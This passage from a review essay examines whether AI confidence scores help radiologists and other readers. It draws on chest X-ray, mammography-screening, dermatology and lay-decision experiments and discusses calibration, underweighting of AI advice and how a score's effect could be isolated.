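By this standard the AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78 per cent of the participants. Ideally combining its score with the radiologist's own estimate would have raised the AUC to 0.88. With the AI, the average distance between radiologists' probabilities and its predictions shrank by 18 per cent, but on average the radiologists came no closer to the experts. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

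Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Seeing the AI's probability for a finding made radiologists more accurate when it was below 20 per cent and less accurate when it was in the middle of the scale. The numbers also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there. Readers who combine information correctly should not become less accurate, because they can always give an uninformative number no weight.

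To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the rule with two adjustable weights:

log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI + d × log odds of the reader's own estimate.

A perfect reader would have b = d = 1 and use the AI's likelihood ratio corrected for overlap. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight (b = 0.26) and their own nearly full weight (d = 0.88). In the example clinic, a reader with these weights who starts at 20 per cent and sees the AI's score of 60 finishes at about 37 per cent, a weight of advice of 0.42. Starting at 5 per cent, the same reader would finish at 13 per cent, a weight of advice of only 0.14. The weight of advice can therefore suggest different levels of trust even when the reader treats the AI's evidence the same way.

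The other error was that radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own estimates, although the two were highly correlated among patients with the same true status. A model that assumed independence fitted far better than models in which radiologists corrected for what they and the AI had both seen. For the reader at 80 per cent who sees a score of 60, the fitted weights give a final estimate of about 87, when it should have fallen to 57.

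This second error makes the scores harmful. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reader who only underweights the AI, and weighs their own estimate correctly, can never do worse with it, because a perfect reader would also have made each change of decision. A reader who ignores the overlap can revise in the wrong direction. In 22.5 per cent of the assessments, the AI's number pointed in one direction if treated as independent and in the opposite direction once corrected for overlap. In those cases, seeing the number increased the radiologists' average error by about 4 percentage points. In another 25 per cent, where the theory predicts a benefit, their error fell by nearly 10 points.

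### How firm the two departures are

The evidence for underweighting is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. The weight of 0.88 is based on the radiologists' own percentages, uncorrected, and these were poorly calibrated. Their average estimate was 23 per cent, while the experts found the two conditions in about 15 per cent of cases. When the researchers recalibrated the radiologists' unaided estimates before fitting the model, the gap between the weights almost disappeared, with 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist.

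The paper calls its results robust to this change, and the model without a correction for overlap does still fit best, but the practical implications are quite different. With weights of 0.60 and 0.64, a reader whose own evidence is worth 20 per cent would respond to the AI's 60 by moving to about 66, not 37. This would mean that radiologists are cautious about all the evidence, including their own, and give the AI's nearly equal weight. It seems safer to conclude that they gave the AI less than its full weight than that they gave it a quarter of it.

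The AI's calibration may have contributed to the harm. Its predictions averaged about 31 per cent in the 159-radiologist design, roughly twice the frequency of the two findings by the experts' standard, so the displayed numbers were probably too high for these patients. The model estimates what each score actually implied, but the radiologists saw only the score itself. A radiologist who took a displayed 40 per cent literally would have become too suspicious, even if they understood perfectly how the evidence overlapped. The researchers leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of the AI.

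A low score brought radiologists' estimates down. This rules out another possible explanation, that radiologists fear liability so much that they let the AI raise their suspicion but never lower it.

How much weight the AI deserved also depends on whose opinion counts as correct. The AI beat 78 per cent of the radiologists when the Mount Sinai panel was the standard, but only 43 to 48 per cent when the researchers used the average opinion of the other participants instead. The panel's habits may favour the AI, and errors the participants share may make them look more accurate than they are when they are compared with each other.

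Neither open distrust nor lack of effort explains the results well. Only 16 per cent of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and a chance to win $120 for accurate answers made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. If radiologists weighed the prediction perfectly, they should see it in every case that is worth their time.

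### Which radiologists gain

Radiologists may also vary widely around the average. In the experiment, 48 per cent of them became more accurate with AI on the two main findings. If a hospital could predict which ones would, it could show scores only to them.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 of the same radiologists and found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who benefited from AI. Weaker radiologists therefore can't be assumed to gain the most, even though they have more to learn from a good AI. The study measured ability on one part of the data and improvement on another, because a radiologist who happens to read a case badly without AI would otherwise seem both less able and more improved, even if the AI did nothing.

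Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined the data again, using all 227 radiologists and adding a second trait. The ABCs are ability, beliefs and calibration. In an earlier experiment by Caplin, Martin and colleagues, members of the public judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Less accurate participants gained more from AI. Among participants of equal ability, those whose confidence matched their accuracy also gained more.

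We have good reason to expect the same of radiologists. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time and knows it can tell roughly when another opinion is more likely to be right than their own, but someone equally accurate who feels 99 per cent sure will reject advice they should take.

Martin turned each probability into a yes or no at 50 per cent and counted how often it agreed with the experts. Across 15 findings, most of them rare, accuracy rose from 90.1 per cent without AI to 90.6 per cent with it. He measured calibration as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence in their decisions and their average accuracy. He calculated both traits from patients other than the one whose case he was using to measure improvement.

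Accuracy alone was weakly related to how much radiologists improved with AI, just short of statistical significance, and calibration alone was unrelated. The two together predicted improvement better. Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate than equally well-calibrated colleagues gained 0.69 percentage points less from AI, while those who were one standard deviation better calibrated than equally accurate colleagues gained 0.49 points more. The 0.49-point difference is small in absolute terms but about as large as the average gain from AI.

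The ability result held up reasonably well when Martin varied the analysis, and was significant in 13 of the 16 versions he tabulates. Calibration was significant in only seven, although its estimated effect always pointed the same way. Neither trait was significant in the 140-radiologist subset meant to match the earlier study. The version that most weakens the theory measures calibration in the usual sense, on the stated probabilities of disease, and there the relationship could easily be due to chance. Martin also did not register the analysis in advance. The idea that self-knowledge helps radiologists use AI therefore remains plausible but unproven.

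Even a reliable profile of a radiologist would not give a single weight for AI advice that held in every case. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, cite earlier research in which people's acceptance of advice depended on their own confidence and the confidence the AI displayed. They propose software that learns these habits for each expert and withholds advice that is unlikely to help. Their tests rely largely on simulated behaviour, so the results do not show that radiologists would read better with the software.

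### Recall after an AI flag in Swedish screening

Radiologists in an experiment know that no patient depends on them, but ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in Swedish breast screening, provides evidence from real decisions. Two radiologists and an AI system read each woman's mammograms independently. If any of the three flagged the examination, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall her. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues analysed these discussions for 54,991 women in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025).

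| Who flagged the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 9.7 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 28 |

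After discussion, a flag from one radiologist alone led to recall three times as often as a flag from the AI alone, even though the results suggest that the AI's flags were more often correct. Of the women recalled after a flag from the AI alone, 22 per cent had cancer, compared with 3.4 per cent of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist alone. As a share of all such flags, whether or not they led to recall, the cancers found came to 1.0 per cent for the AI and 0.5 per cent for the radiologist.

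Some of the AI's advantage came from early cancers still confined to the ducts, where the benefit of treatment is less clear. For invasive cancers alone, Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives a PPV of 13 per cent for the AI and 3.07 per cent for one radiologist. The gap is narrower but still fourfold, though it is based on about 11 cancers in one group and 8 in the other.

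A higher PPV does not prove that radiologists distrusted the AI, either. If 20 of the 86 women recalled after an AI flag had obvious tumours, with a 90 per cent chance of cancer, and the other 66 had a 2 per cent chance, about 22 per cent of the group would have cancer. If the women flagged by one radiologist all had a 3.4 per cent chance, a panel that recalled everyone at 2 per cent or more would have treated both groups alike and still produced the observed PPVs. To tell whether the panel distrusted the AI, we would need to know the chance of cancer in the women it only just decided not to recall, which these averages do not reveal.

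The groups also differ in that two radiologists had already looked at each examination flagged only by the AI and seen nothing worth discussing. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' caution that such mammograms may contain signs "less obvious for a radiologist". It also describes two women with cancer whom the panel recalled although neither radiologist had flagged their examinations. The AI had scored the examinations 73 and 54, and the woman with the higher score already had cancer in a lymph node.

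The panel's decisions in the rows with two flags are harder to explain as good judgement. It recalled 57 per cent of the women flagged by two radiologists but not the AI, and 39 per cent of those flagged by the AI and one radiologist. Yet the second group had almost seven times as many detected cancers per flag. The panel seems to have given too little weight to the AI's result, both when it flagged a woman and when it did not. This fits the underweighting found with chest X-rays, but a panel would behave the same way if it simply found it easier to act on what two colleagues can see.

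Warren and colleagues examined 93 cases in which British arbitrators overruled a correct AI recall. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87 per cent of these cases, compared with 48 per cent of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. Their dissatisfaction was often fair, since many of the AI's boxes had missed the cancer, but in 24 cases the AI had marked only the cancer. Even then, rejecting the mark was not necessarily careless, because 52 of the 93 cancers were found only at the next screening round and may have been barely visible. Three quarters of the women also had earlier mammograms, against half of the arbitrated cases overall, so a patch that had not changed for years may have reassured the arbitrators.

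None of these screening results shows the effect of the score itself, because the researchers compared flags and did not vary whether the panel saw a number. Follow-up in the Swedish trial could at least show whether the panel was right to dismiss the AI's flags or merely distrusted them. The panel did not recall 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. If it had recalled women flagged only by the AI as often as women flagged by only one radiologist, it would have recalled about 181 more. Six cancers among those 181 would have matched the rate found among women recalled after one radiologist's flag. The researchers plan to count the cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

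## Experiments that add a score to a classification

Researchers can isolate the effect of a score only by showing readers the same classification with and without it. Very few have done this, and most experiments instead compare a full AI display with no AI at all. One experiment added numbers to a classification as a separate step, but every participant took the steps in the same order.

### Percentages without a verdict in the 1990s

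In one of the first studies of this kind, *Improving breast cancer diagnosis with computer-aided diagnosis* (1999), Jiang, Nishikawa and colleagues gave ten radiologists 104 mammograms with clustered microcalcifications, which are small specks of calcium. Biopsies had shown that 46 of the clusters were malignant and 58 benign. A program measured eight features of each cluster and showed the radiologists only a percentage likelihood of malignancy, without classifying the cluster as malignant or benign.

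*Methods for improving the accuracy in differential diagnosis on radiologic examinations* (2000), a patent from the same group by Nishikawa, Ashizawa and colleagues, describes how to calculate such a percentage from a neural network's output, using Bayes' theorem and a stated prevalence. The result has a definite meaning, unlike many scores on current products.

With the percentage, the radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.75. On average, each recommended biopsy for 6.4 more malignant clusters and 6.0 fewer benign ones. The fewer recommendations to biopsy benign clusters suggest that the percentage did more than alarm radiologists, since alarm would have increased biopsies in both groups. Practice is also unlikely to explain the improvement. *Comparison of independent double readings and computer-aided diagnosis (CAD)* (2006), which describes ten radiologists and the same mix of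 104 cases, reports a counterbalanced order, so neither condition always came first.

In *Improvement of radiologists' characterization of mammographic masses by using computer-aided diagnosis*, Chan, Sahiner and colleagues (1999) tested a relative rating of malignancy instead of a percentage. Six radiologists reading 238 images had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.92 without the rating and between 0.87 and 0.96 with it. The computer alone reached 0.92. Apparently a number can help radiologists even if it isn't a probability, at least if it ranks lesions as well as the best unaided radiologist does.

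But both experiments compared showing a number with showing no advice, as did the later one with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays. A classification of "malignant" or "benign" from the same programs, without a number, might have helped just as much.

### A verdict, then a verdict with probabilities

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, came closer to separating the two. They recruited 28 clinicians in the United States, about 60 per cent of them radiologists and the rest oncologists and other professionals involved in breast cancer care. The clinicians worked online and classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI they used was 81 per cent accurate.

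After ten images without AI, the clinicians went through four stages of ten images each. The first stage showed only the AI's classification. The second added its probability for each of the three classes, the third also marked the suspected location of the tumour, and the fourth distinguished areas of high and low confidence within that location.

For each image, the clinicians rated their trust in the AI's suggestion and their agreement with it on five-point scales. Only those who disagreed entered their own diagnosis. The researchers recorded the AI's verdict as the diagnosis of anyone who agreed, but do not explain how they treated neutral ratings.

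In Rezaeian and colleagues' analysis, the "confidence score" is the highest of the three class probabilities. It measures the AI's confidence in its classification, not the likelihood of malignancy, so a score of 95 per cent could accompany "healthy". The researchers split the images at a score of 90 per cent and compared each group with the images from the verdict-only stage.

| Difference from verdict alone | Score below 90% | Score of 90% or more |
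|---|---|---|
| Trust (five-point scale) | −0.163 (p = 0.023) | +0.103 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement (five-point scale) | −0.186 (p = 0.005) | +0.108 (p = 0.121) |
| Time per image | +0.131 (p = 0.009) | −0.012 (p = 0.818) |
| Share of correct diagnoses | −0.087 (p = 0.675) | −0.015 (p = 0.020) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true difference were zero. At the usual threshold of 0.05, low scores were significantly associated with less trust, less agreement and slower decisions. The changes in trust and agreement were small, less than a fifth of a point, but the change in time was substantial compared with the verdict-only stage's average of 0.260 on the same scale.

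We would hope that a score makes clinicians cautious about uncertain verdicts, but the comparison would probably show some of this caution even if every clinician had ignored the numbers. An AI tends to be unsure about images that are hard to classify, and its verdicts on those images are more likely to look wrong to a clinician. The verdict-only stage contained both easy and hard images, but the researchers did not record the AI's confidence for them, so they compared hard images and easy images with the same mixture of both. To isolate the effect of a low score, they would have had to compare low-confidence images with and without the score visible.

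Two thirds of the images with scores also came from the stages that showed the tumour's location, so the clinicians may have been reacting to a badly placed mark.

### Whether high scores caused overreliance

Trust was a tenth of a point higher with high scores, but this rise could easily be due to chance, as could the rise in agreement. Yet the study's most striking claim is that high scores substantially increased trust and led to overreliance, which reduced accuracy. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2026) repeat this claim in the abstract of the journal version, which has the same title.

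The accuracy figures are odd because a fall of 1.5 percentage points for high scores is statistically significant, while a fall of 8.7 points for low scores in the same analysis is far from significant. The coefficients and p-values imply standard errors (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.6 points for high scores and 21 points for low scores. For trust, agreement and time, the two standard errors differ by only about 5 per cent.

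Two entries in the table were most likely swapped. Switching either the two coefficients or the two p-values gives standard errors of about 3.6 and 3.7 points, as expected. If the coefficients are in the wrong places, accuracy fell by 8.7 points on images with high scores, and the result is stronger than the paper reports. If the p-values are in the wrong places, the significant fall was on images with low scores, and the claim about high scores has no support.

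*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, an earlier paper by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), helps to decide between them. It evidently analysed the same 28 clinicians, since average trust and agreement in the verdict-only stage are identical in both papers, but it compared the stages instead of the scores.

| Display | Trust | Agreement | Correct diagnoses |
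|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 3.03 | 3.22 | 73.6% |
| With class probabilities | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.5 points |
| With probabilities and location | +0.06 | +0.04 | −7.3 points (p = 0.005) |
| With graded location as well | −0.15 | −0.15 (p = 0.048) | −6.8 points (p = 0.009) |

Accuracy averaged 4.5 points lower across the three stages with scores than with the verdict alone. The two papers' figures for trust, agreement and time are consistent with each other if about 56 per cent of the scores were below 90. Then a fall of 8.7 points for high scores and 1.5 for low ones would average 4.7 points, close to the reported 4.5. Swapping the two falls would give an average of 5.5. So clinicians were probably less accurate on images with high scores, and by more than the published table shows.

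That still doesn't show overreliance, which would mean clinicians accepting wrong verdicts that they would have rejected without the score. The researchers did not report results separately for right and wrong verdicts, and the clinicians never recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so nobody knows what they would have decided on their own. Even separate results would cover only about 53 readings of a wrong verdict per stage, since each stage had 280 readings and the AI is wrong 19 per cent of the time.

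Accuracy barely changed when the display added probabilities to the verdict, and fell only when it added the location. In the probability stage, a loss on high-scoring images could have cancelled a gain on low-scoring ones, but the simpler explanation is that the location marks, or something else about the later stages, caused the fall rather than the probabilities.

The cause could be fatigue, since all the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, or it could be the images. If everyone saw the same ten images in a stage, one additional AI error could lower accuracy by nearly ten points among clinicians who usually agreed with the AI.

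Moving from a verdict to probabilities, the part of this experiment most relevant to malignancy scores, did not significantly change trust, agreement, time or accuracy, though the data are compatible with a loss or gain in accuracy of up to about 5 points. The clinicians did rate the AI as less accurate once they saw its probabilities, by 0.32 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.011), perhaps because "malignant" sounds more certain than "malignant, 70 per cent".

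### A heatmap, then a verdict with a percentage

In other experiments, participants see the score and the classification together. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) studied 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who looked for fractures and other pathology on X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant received three of the study's 21 examinations at random. The AI had performed well on its test set but was right on only 12 of the 21.

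Each examination had two or more images. Participants judged each image, saw a heatmap and judged the image again. After the last image, they read a sentence stating whether the AI had found pathology and with what percentage certainty, then gave a verdict on the whole examination.

| Correct judgements (%) | Before AI | After heatmap | After verdict and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2 | 52.8 | 60.6 |
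| AI right | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| AI wrong | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Pathology present | 62.7 | 58.5 | 70.3 |
| No pathology | 47.8 | 48.6 | 53.4 |

When pathology was present, accuracy fell after participants saw the heatmap, then rose above its starting level after they saw the verdict with its percentage. Both changes were statistically significant, but they do not necessarily mean that the heatmap misled participants and the verdict and percentage corrected their errors.

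The rise may have another cause, because the analysis compared judgements of single images, made before the AI's verdict, with judgements of the whole examination, made after it. A fracture may be visible from only one angle, so a participant who correctly saw nothing on the other image would count as wrong. They would be more likely to count as right once they could consider both images. The researchers also asked for a judgement of the whole examination just before they revealed the verdict, but they left this natural baseline out of the analysis.

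Even with that baseline, the experiment could not separate the effect of the percentage from that of the verdict, because no one saw the verdict without the percentage. The researchers also did not test whether participants followed the AI's verdict more often when the percentage was higher. The percentages would have been poor guides in some cases. For one examination with pathology, the AI gave a certainty of 99.3 per cent that there was none.

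Participants' stated trust also predicted their behaviour poorly. It fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 during the study, among both students and qualified radiographers. Yet students said the verdict and percentage had changed their minds in 32.7 per cent of cases, compared with 19.3 per cent for qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3.

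A more recent experiment keeps better records but combines even more in one display. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), readers recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's verdict, a percentage and a heatmap together, and decided again. The percentage has an unusual definition. If p is the AI's probability that the finding is present, the display shows

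|2p − 1| × 100.

A probability of 0.5 appears as 0 per cent, and 0.8 as 60 per cent. Readers who took the 60 as the chance that the verdict was right would trust it too little, because a calibrated AI would be right in 80 per cent of such cases. Experiments with this display and with Rezaeian and colleagues' class probabilities would both test "showing AI confidence", but readers would see very different numbers for the same output.

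### Seven probabilities or one

Dermatologists have tested which kind of number to show. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 doctors and other readers from 41 countries, just over half of them qualified dermatologists. The readers assigned each skin lesion to one of seven diagnoses, three of them malignant, first alone and then with one of four aids:

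- the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- its probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the AI had retrieved
- the share of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis

Accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent when readers saw the AI's seven probabilities, and it also rose when they saw the figures from human readers. The single probability of malignancy did not improve accuracy, and neither did the similar images, which readers increasingly ignored as the study went on.

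The task almost guaranteed this result, so it is not good evidence against malignancy scores. A reader who has to choose among seven diagnoses learns little from "84 per cent malignant", which leaves three candidates. Tschandl and colleagues point out that the same number might be useful for deciding whether to perform a biopsy, but they did not test that.

It is also unclear why the seven probabilities helped. They showed readers which diagnosis the AI preferred, and none of the aids named that diagnosis without numbers. Rezaeian and colleagues' later experiment did test a classification alone, and adding three class probabilities to it produced no detectable gain. The tasks and readers were different, but it seems quite possible that most of the benefit in dermatology came from the name of the top diagnosis.

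There is some evidence that the size of the numbers mattered. When readers disagreed with the AI, they changed their diagnosis more often if it gave its own top choice a much higher probability than theirs. They also changed fewer of the diagnoses they were confident about (14.7 per cent) than of the others (37.5 per cent).

However, the experimenters did not control the gap between the probabilities. It was presumably widest for lesions with a typical appearance, where a second look would have changed some readers' minds anyway. The same problem affects a more recent result from chest imaging. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that successful collaboration between radiologists and language models was more likely when the model was more confident, with an odds ratio of 3.82. If models are more often right when they are more confident,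 readers who follow them will succeed more often in those cases, whether or not they pay attention to the number.

In a further test with 155 readers, Tschandl and colleagues rearranged the AI's probabilities whenever it favoured the correct diagnosis, so that a random wrong one ranked highest. The median reader's accuracy had risen by 9.5 percentage points with the genuine output, but fell by 6.3 points with the false one. Readers at every level of experience were vulnerable. Because the false output changed both the preferred diagnosis and the probabilities, the result is evidence of overreliance on the AI, but only indirect evidence of overreliance on its probabilities.

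### A design that would isolate the score

No trial seems to have randomly assigned radiologists to see the same verdict with or without a number and compared the two groups directly. *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* has the displays best suited to that comparison. Ten radiologists, two of them trainees, read 140 chest X-rays, 81 of which showed a confirmed lung nodule. They read with no AI or with one of three displays: text, text with a confidence score, or text with a score and an overlay on the image. Comparing text alone with text plus a score would isolate the number's effect, but the researchers set out to compare each display with no AI. With so few readers, the results of two such comparisons can easily differ by chance.

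Randomising what radiologists see is feasible. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomised the format of written explanations and collected 2,020 assessments. A similar experiment on scores would keep the images, verdicts and marks identical, and randomise whether the score appears for each reader and case. Each reader would see a case only once, so they could not recall it from an earlier reading, and other readers would see the same case with the opposite display. Easy and hard images would then be equally common in both conditions, which removes the main weakness of Rezaeian and colleagues' comparison. Readers who have just seen many scores may still guess the hidden ones, so it would be better to group cases into blocks with and without scores and randomise the order of the blocks.

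Readers would record their own estimate before seeing the AI's output, both as a probability and as a decision about recall or biopsy. The interesting cases are those in which that decision differs from the AI's. Let R be the share of these disagreements in which readers switch to the AI's verdict when it is right, and W the share in which they switch when it is wrong. With subscripts 1 for a visible score and 0 for a hidden one, the quantity to estimate is

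(R₁ − R₀) − (W₁ − W₀).

The result is zero if the score only makes the AI more persuasive, and positive if it helps readers tell good advice from bad.

An experiment can produce a positive result only if the score distinguishes the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones in cases where the reader and the AI disagree. Researchers should check this beforehand, because a score can do well overall by being high on easy cases, where readers and AI agree and no one needs advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from outside medicine. Teams of expert quiz players answered questions, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems. When humans and AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's confidence was little better than chance, so even a perfectly rational player could have gained almost nothing from the scores.

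Experiments would also benefit from a display with a false number, taken at random from another case with the same verdict. Such numbers would look plausible but contain no information about the image. If they increased how often readers followed the AI by as much as the real numbers did, the mere presence of a number would explain the effect.

The main obstacle is the number of readings needed. If 20 readers each read 200 cases, half with a visible score, and disagree with the AI in a fifth of them, there are 800 disagreements. If the AI is right in 70 per cent of those, each condition has 280 in which it is right and 120 in which it is wrong. Even if every reading were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the result would extend about 15 percentage points in either direction. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points would require nearly 19,000 readings.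 In the largest part of the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, 159 radiologists produced about half that many, enough to detect an effect of about 14 points.

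## Whether a better calibrated score makes a better calibrated reader

Even a perfectly calibrated score does not guarantee that the reader's final estimates will be calibrated. The argument for calibrating scores is that if 30 of 100 women given a score of 30 per cent have cancer, a reader who understands this will move towards the score in proportion and so reach calibrated estimates. Most commercial scores, however, have not been shown to be calibrated for the clinic's own patients. Even when both the score and the reader's first estimate are calibrated, a reader who settles halfway between them can end up far too low, by the earlier rule for combining two opinions.

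Evidence on the other steps comes mostly from lay people doing everyday tasks. These experiments have one advantage over the radiology studies, because several changed the number without changing the AI's answers.

### Whether people notice a misleading score

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants chose among three cities, saw the AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and chose again. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every group, but its average confidence differed.

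| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Only 29 per cent of the people with the underconfident AI and 26 per cent of those with the overconfident one noticed the miscalibration. Most thought the confidence was about right. Calibration still helped, because people took the number at face value and did better when it was correct. This is a good argument for calibrating scores, but it also suggests that users can't be expected to correct a bad one.

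In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed that the AI was over- or underconfident and gave feedback on each practice task. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration. They accepted fewer of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of the right ones. Their accuracy did not significantly improve.

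### Following the score in proportion

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested whether people follow a calibrated number more closely. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. One group of 150 saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 played loan officers and saw the probability that a borrower would repay.

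Calibration reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from about 9 percentage points for rain and about 6 for loans to less than 1 for each. But the participants' decisions tracked the calibrated numbers hardly any better than the uncalibrated ones.

What did help was a correction based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of decisions under risk. According to the theory, people treat a stated probability p as if it were

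w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used, 90 per cent feels like 79 per cent and 2 per cent feels like 6. The correction displays a more extreme number so that people perceive the true probability. With the correction, decisions correlated more strongly with the predictions in both tasks. Some of this increase may be statistical, because spreading out the displayed numbers tends to raise a correlation even if people respond to each point as before. The higher correlation also does not show that the decisions were better.

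An older experiment shows more directly that people can respond to a score sensibly and gain nothing. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 Mechanical Turk workers predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made their own prediction, then decided whether to use the AI's. Half also read that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar people, and these figures were well calibrated.

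Workers who did not see the AI's confidence switched to its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw it switched much more often when the confidence was above 80 per cent. Designers hope a score will have this effect, but the final predictions did not become more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to which cases people and the AI got wrong. The workers were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent, and the workers were less accurate at every level of AI confidence. They relied on their own judgement when the AI's confidence was low, although it was no better than the AI's, and they usually already agreed with the AI when its confidence was high. A low confidence score is a reason to prefer one's own judgement only if that judgement is better than the AI's on those cases.

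### Recovering from the AI's errors

Average accuracy can hide whether a score helps people catch the AI's mistakes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this separately in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They divided 100 university students in science and engineering into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten visual puzzles, which involved finding the missing panel of a pattern. They chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

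Students who saw the AI's probability for every answer recovered from 30 of 80 AI errors (37.5 per cent), meaning that they rejected the wrong answer and found the right one. Students who saw an explanation written by a language model recovered from 13 of 80 (16.2 per cent).

The gap is large, but the test across the four groups with AI fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and these groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Students with probabilities also agreed with fewer of the AI's right answers, 75.8 against 84.2 per cent. The probabilities came from a network trained on such puzzles and the explanations came from a different AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so one system's errors may have been easier to spot.

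The second task reversed the order. Another 80 students, 20 per group, answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, and ChatGPT-5 got six of them right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI was right | Recovered when AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
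| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The first two rows differ only in whether the students saw the AI's probabilities. Those who saw them agreed with its right answers 7.5 points less often and recovered from its wrong ones 7.5 points more often. They seem to have become more sceptical of the AI in general, not better at telling when it was wrong. The probabilities were little help in spotting errors, because the model often assigned very high ones to wrong answers. Only the group with the language model's explanations beat the AI's own 60 per cent. Because the task, the AI and the explanations all changed between the two experiments, Cohen and colleagues can't say which change caused the reversal.

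### Why a calibrated score can still mislead a rational reader

The workers who predicted incomes had little to add to the AI. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that a calibrated score can also fail a reader who knows something useful. The proof assumes that a rational reader who would order a biopsy given her own suspicion and the AI's score would still order it if either were higher.

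In an invented example, the AI gives each of 12,000 women a score of 1 or 3 per cent. Before seeing the score, the reader is either worried or not. Each cell shows how many of the women have cancer.

| Reader's own view | AI score 1% | AI score 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Not worried | 50 of 9,000 (0.6%) | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) |
| Worried | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| All women | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |

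The score is perfectly calibrated. The reader's worry is informative too, since 3.3 per cent of the women she worries about have cancer, compared with 1 per cent of the others. Yet when the reader is worried and the score is high, the chance of cancer is 1.5 per cent. This could happen if the same harmless overlap of tissue often worries the reader and raises the score, while a reader who worries despite a low score has noticed something the AI can't detect, such as a lump she can feel.

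With a biopsy threshold of 2 per cent, the best policy is to biopsy when only the reader or only the AI flags a case, but not when both do. No consistent reader would follow this policy. If she biopsies the two groups above the threshold, she must also biopsy the 1,000 women flagged by both, whose risk is below it.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose that scores should satisfy a further condition, which they call human alignment. Let S be the score, H the reader's confidence before seeing it, and D = 1 if the woman has cancer. The score is perfectly aligned if

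P(D = 1 | S = s, H = h) ≤ P(D = 1 | S = s′, H = h′)

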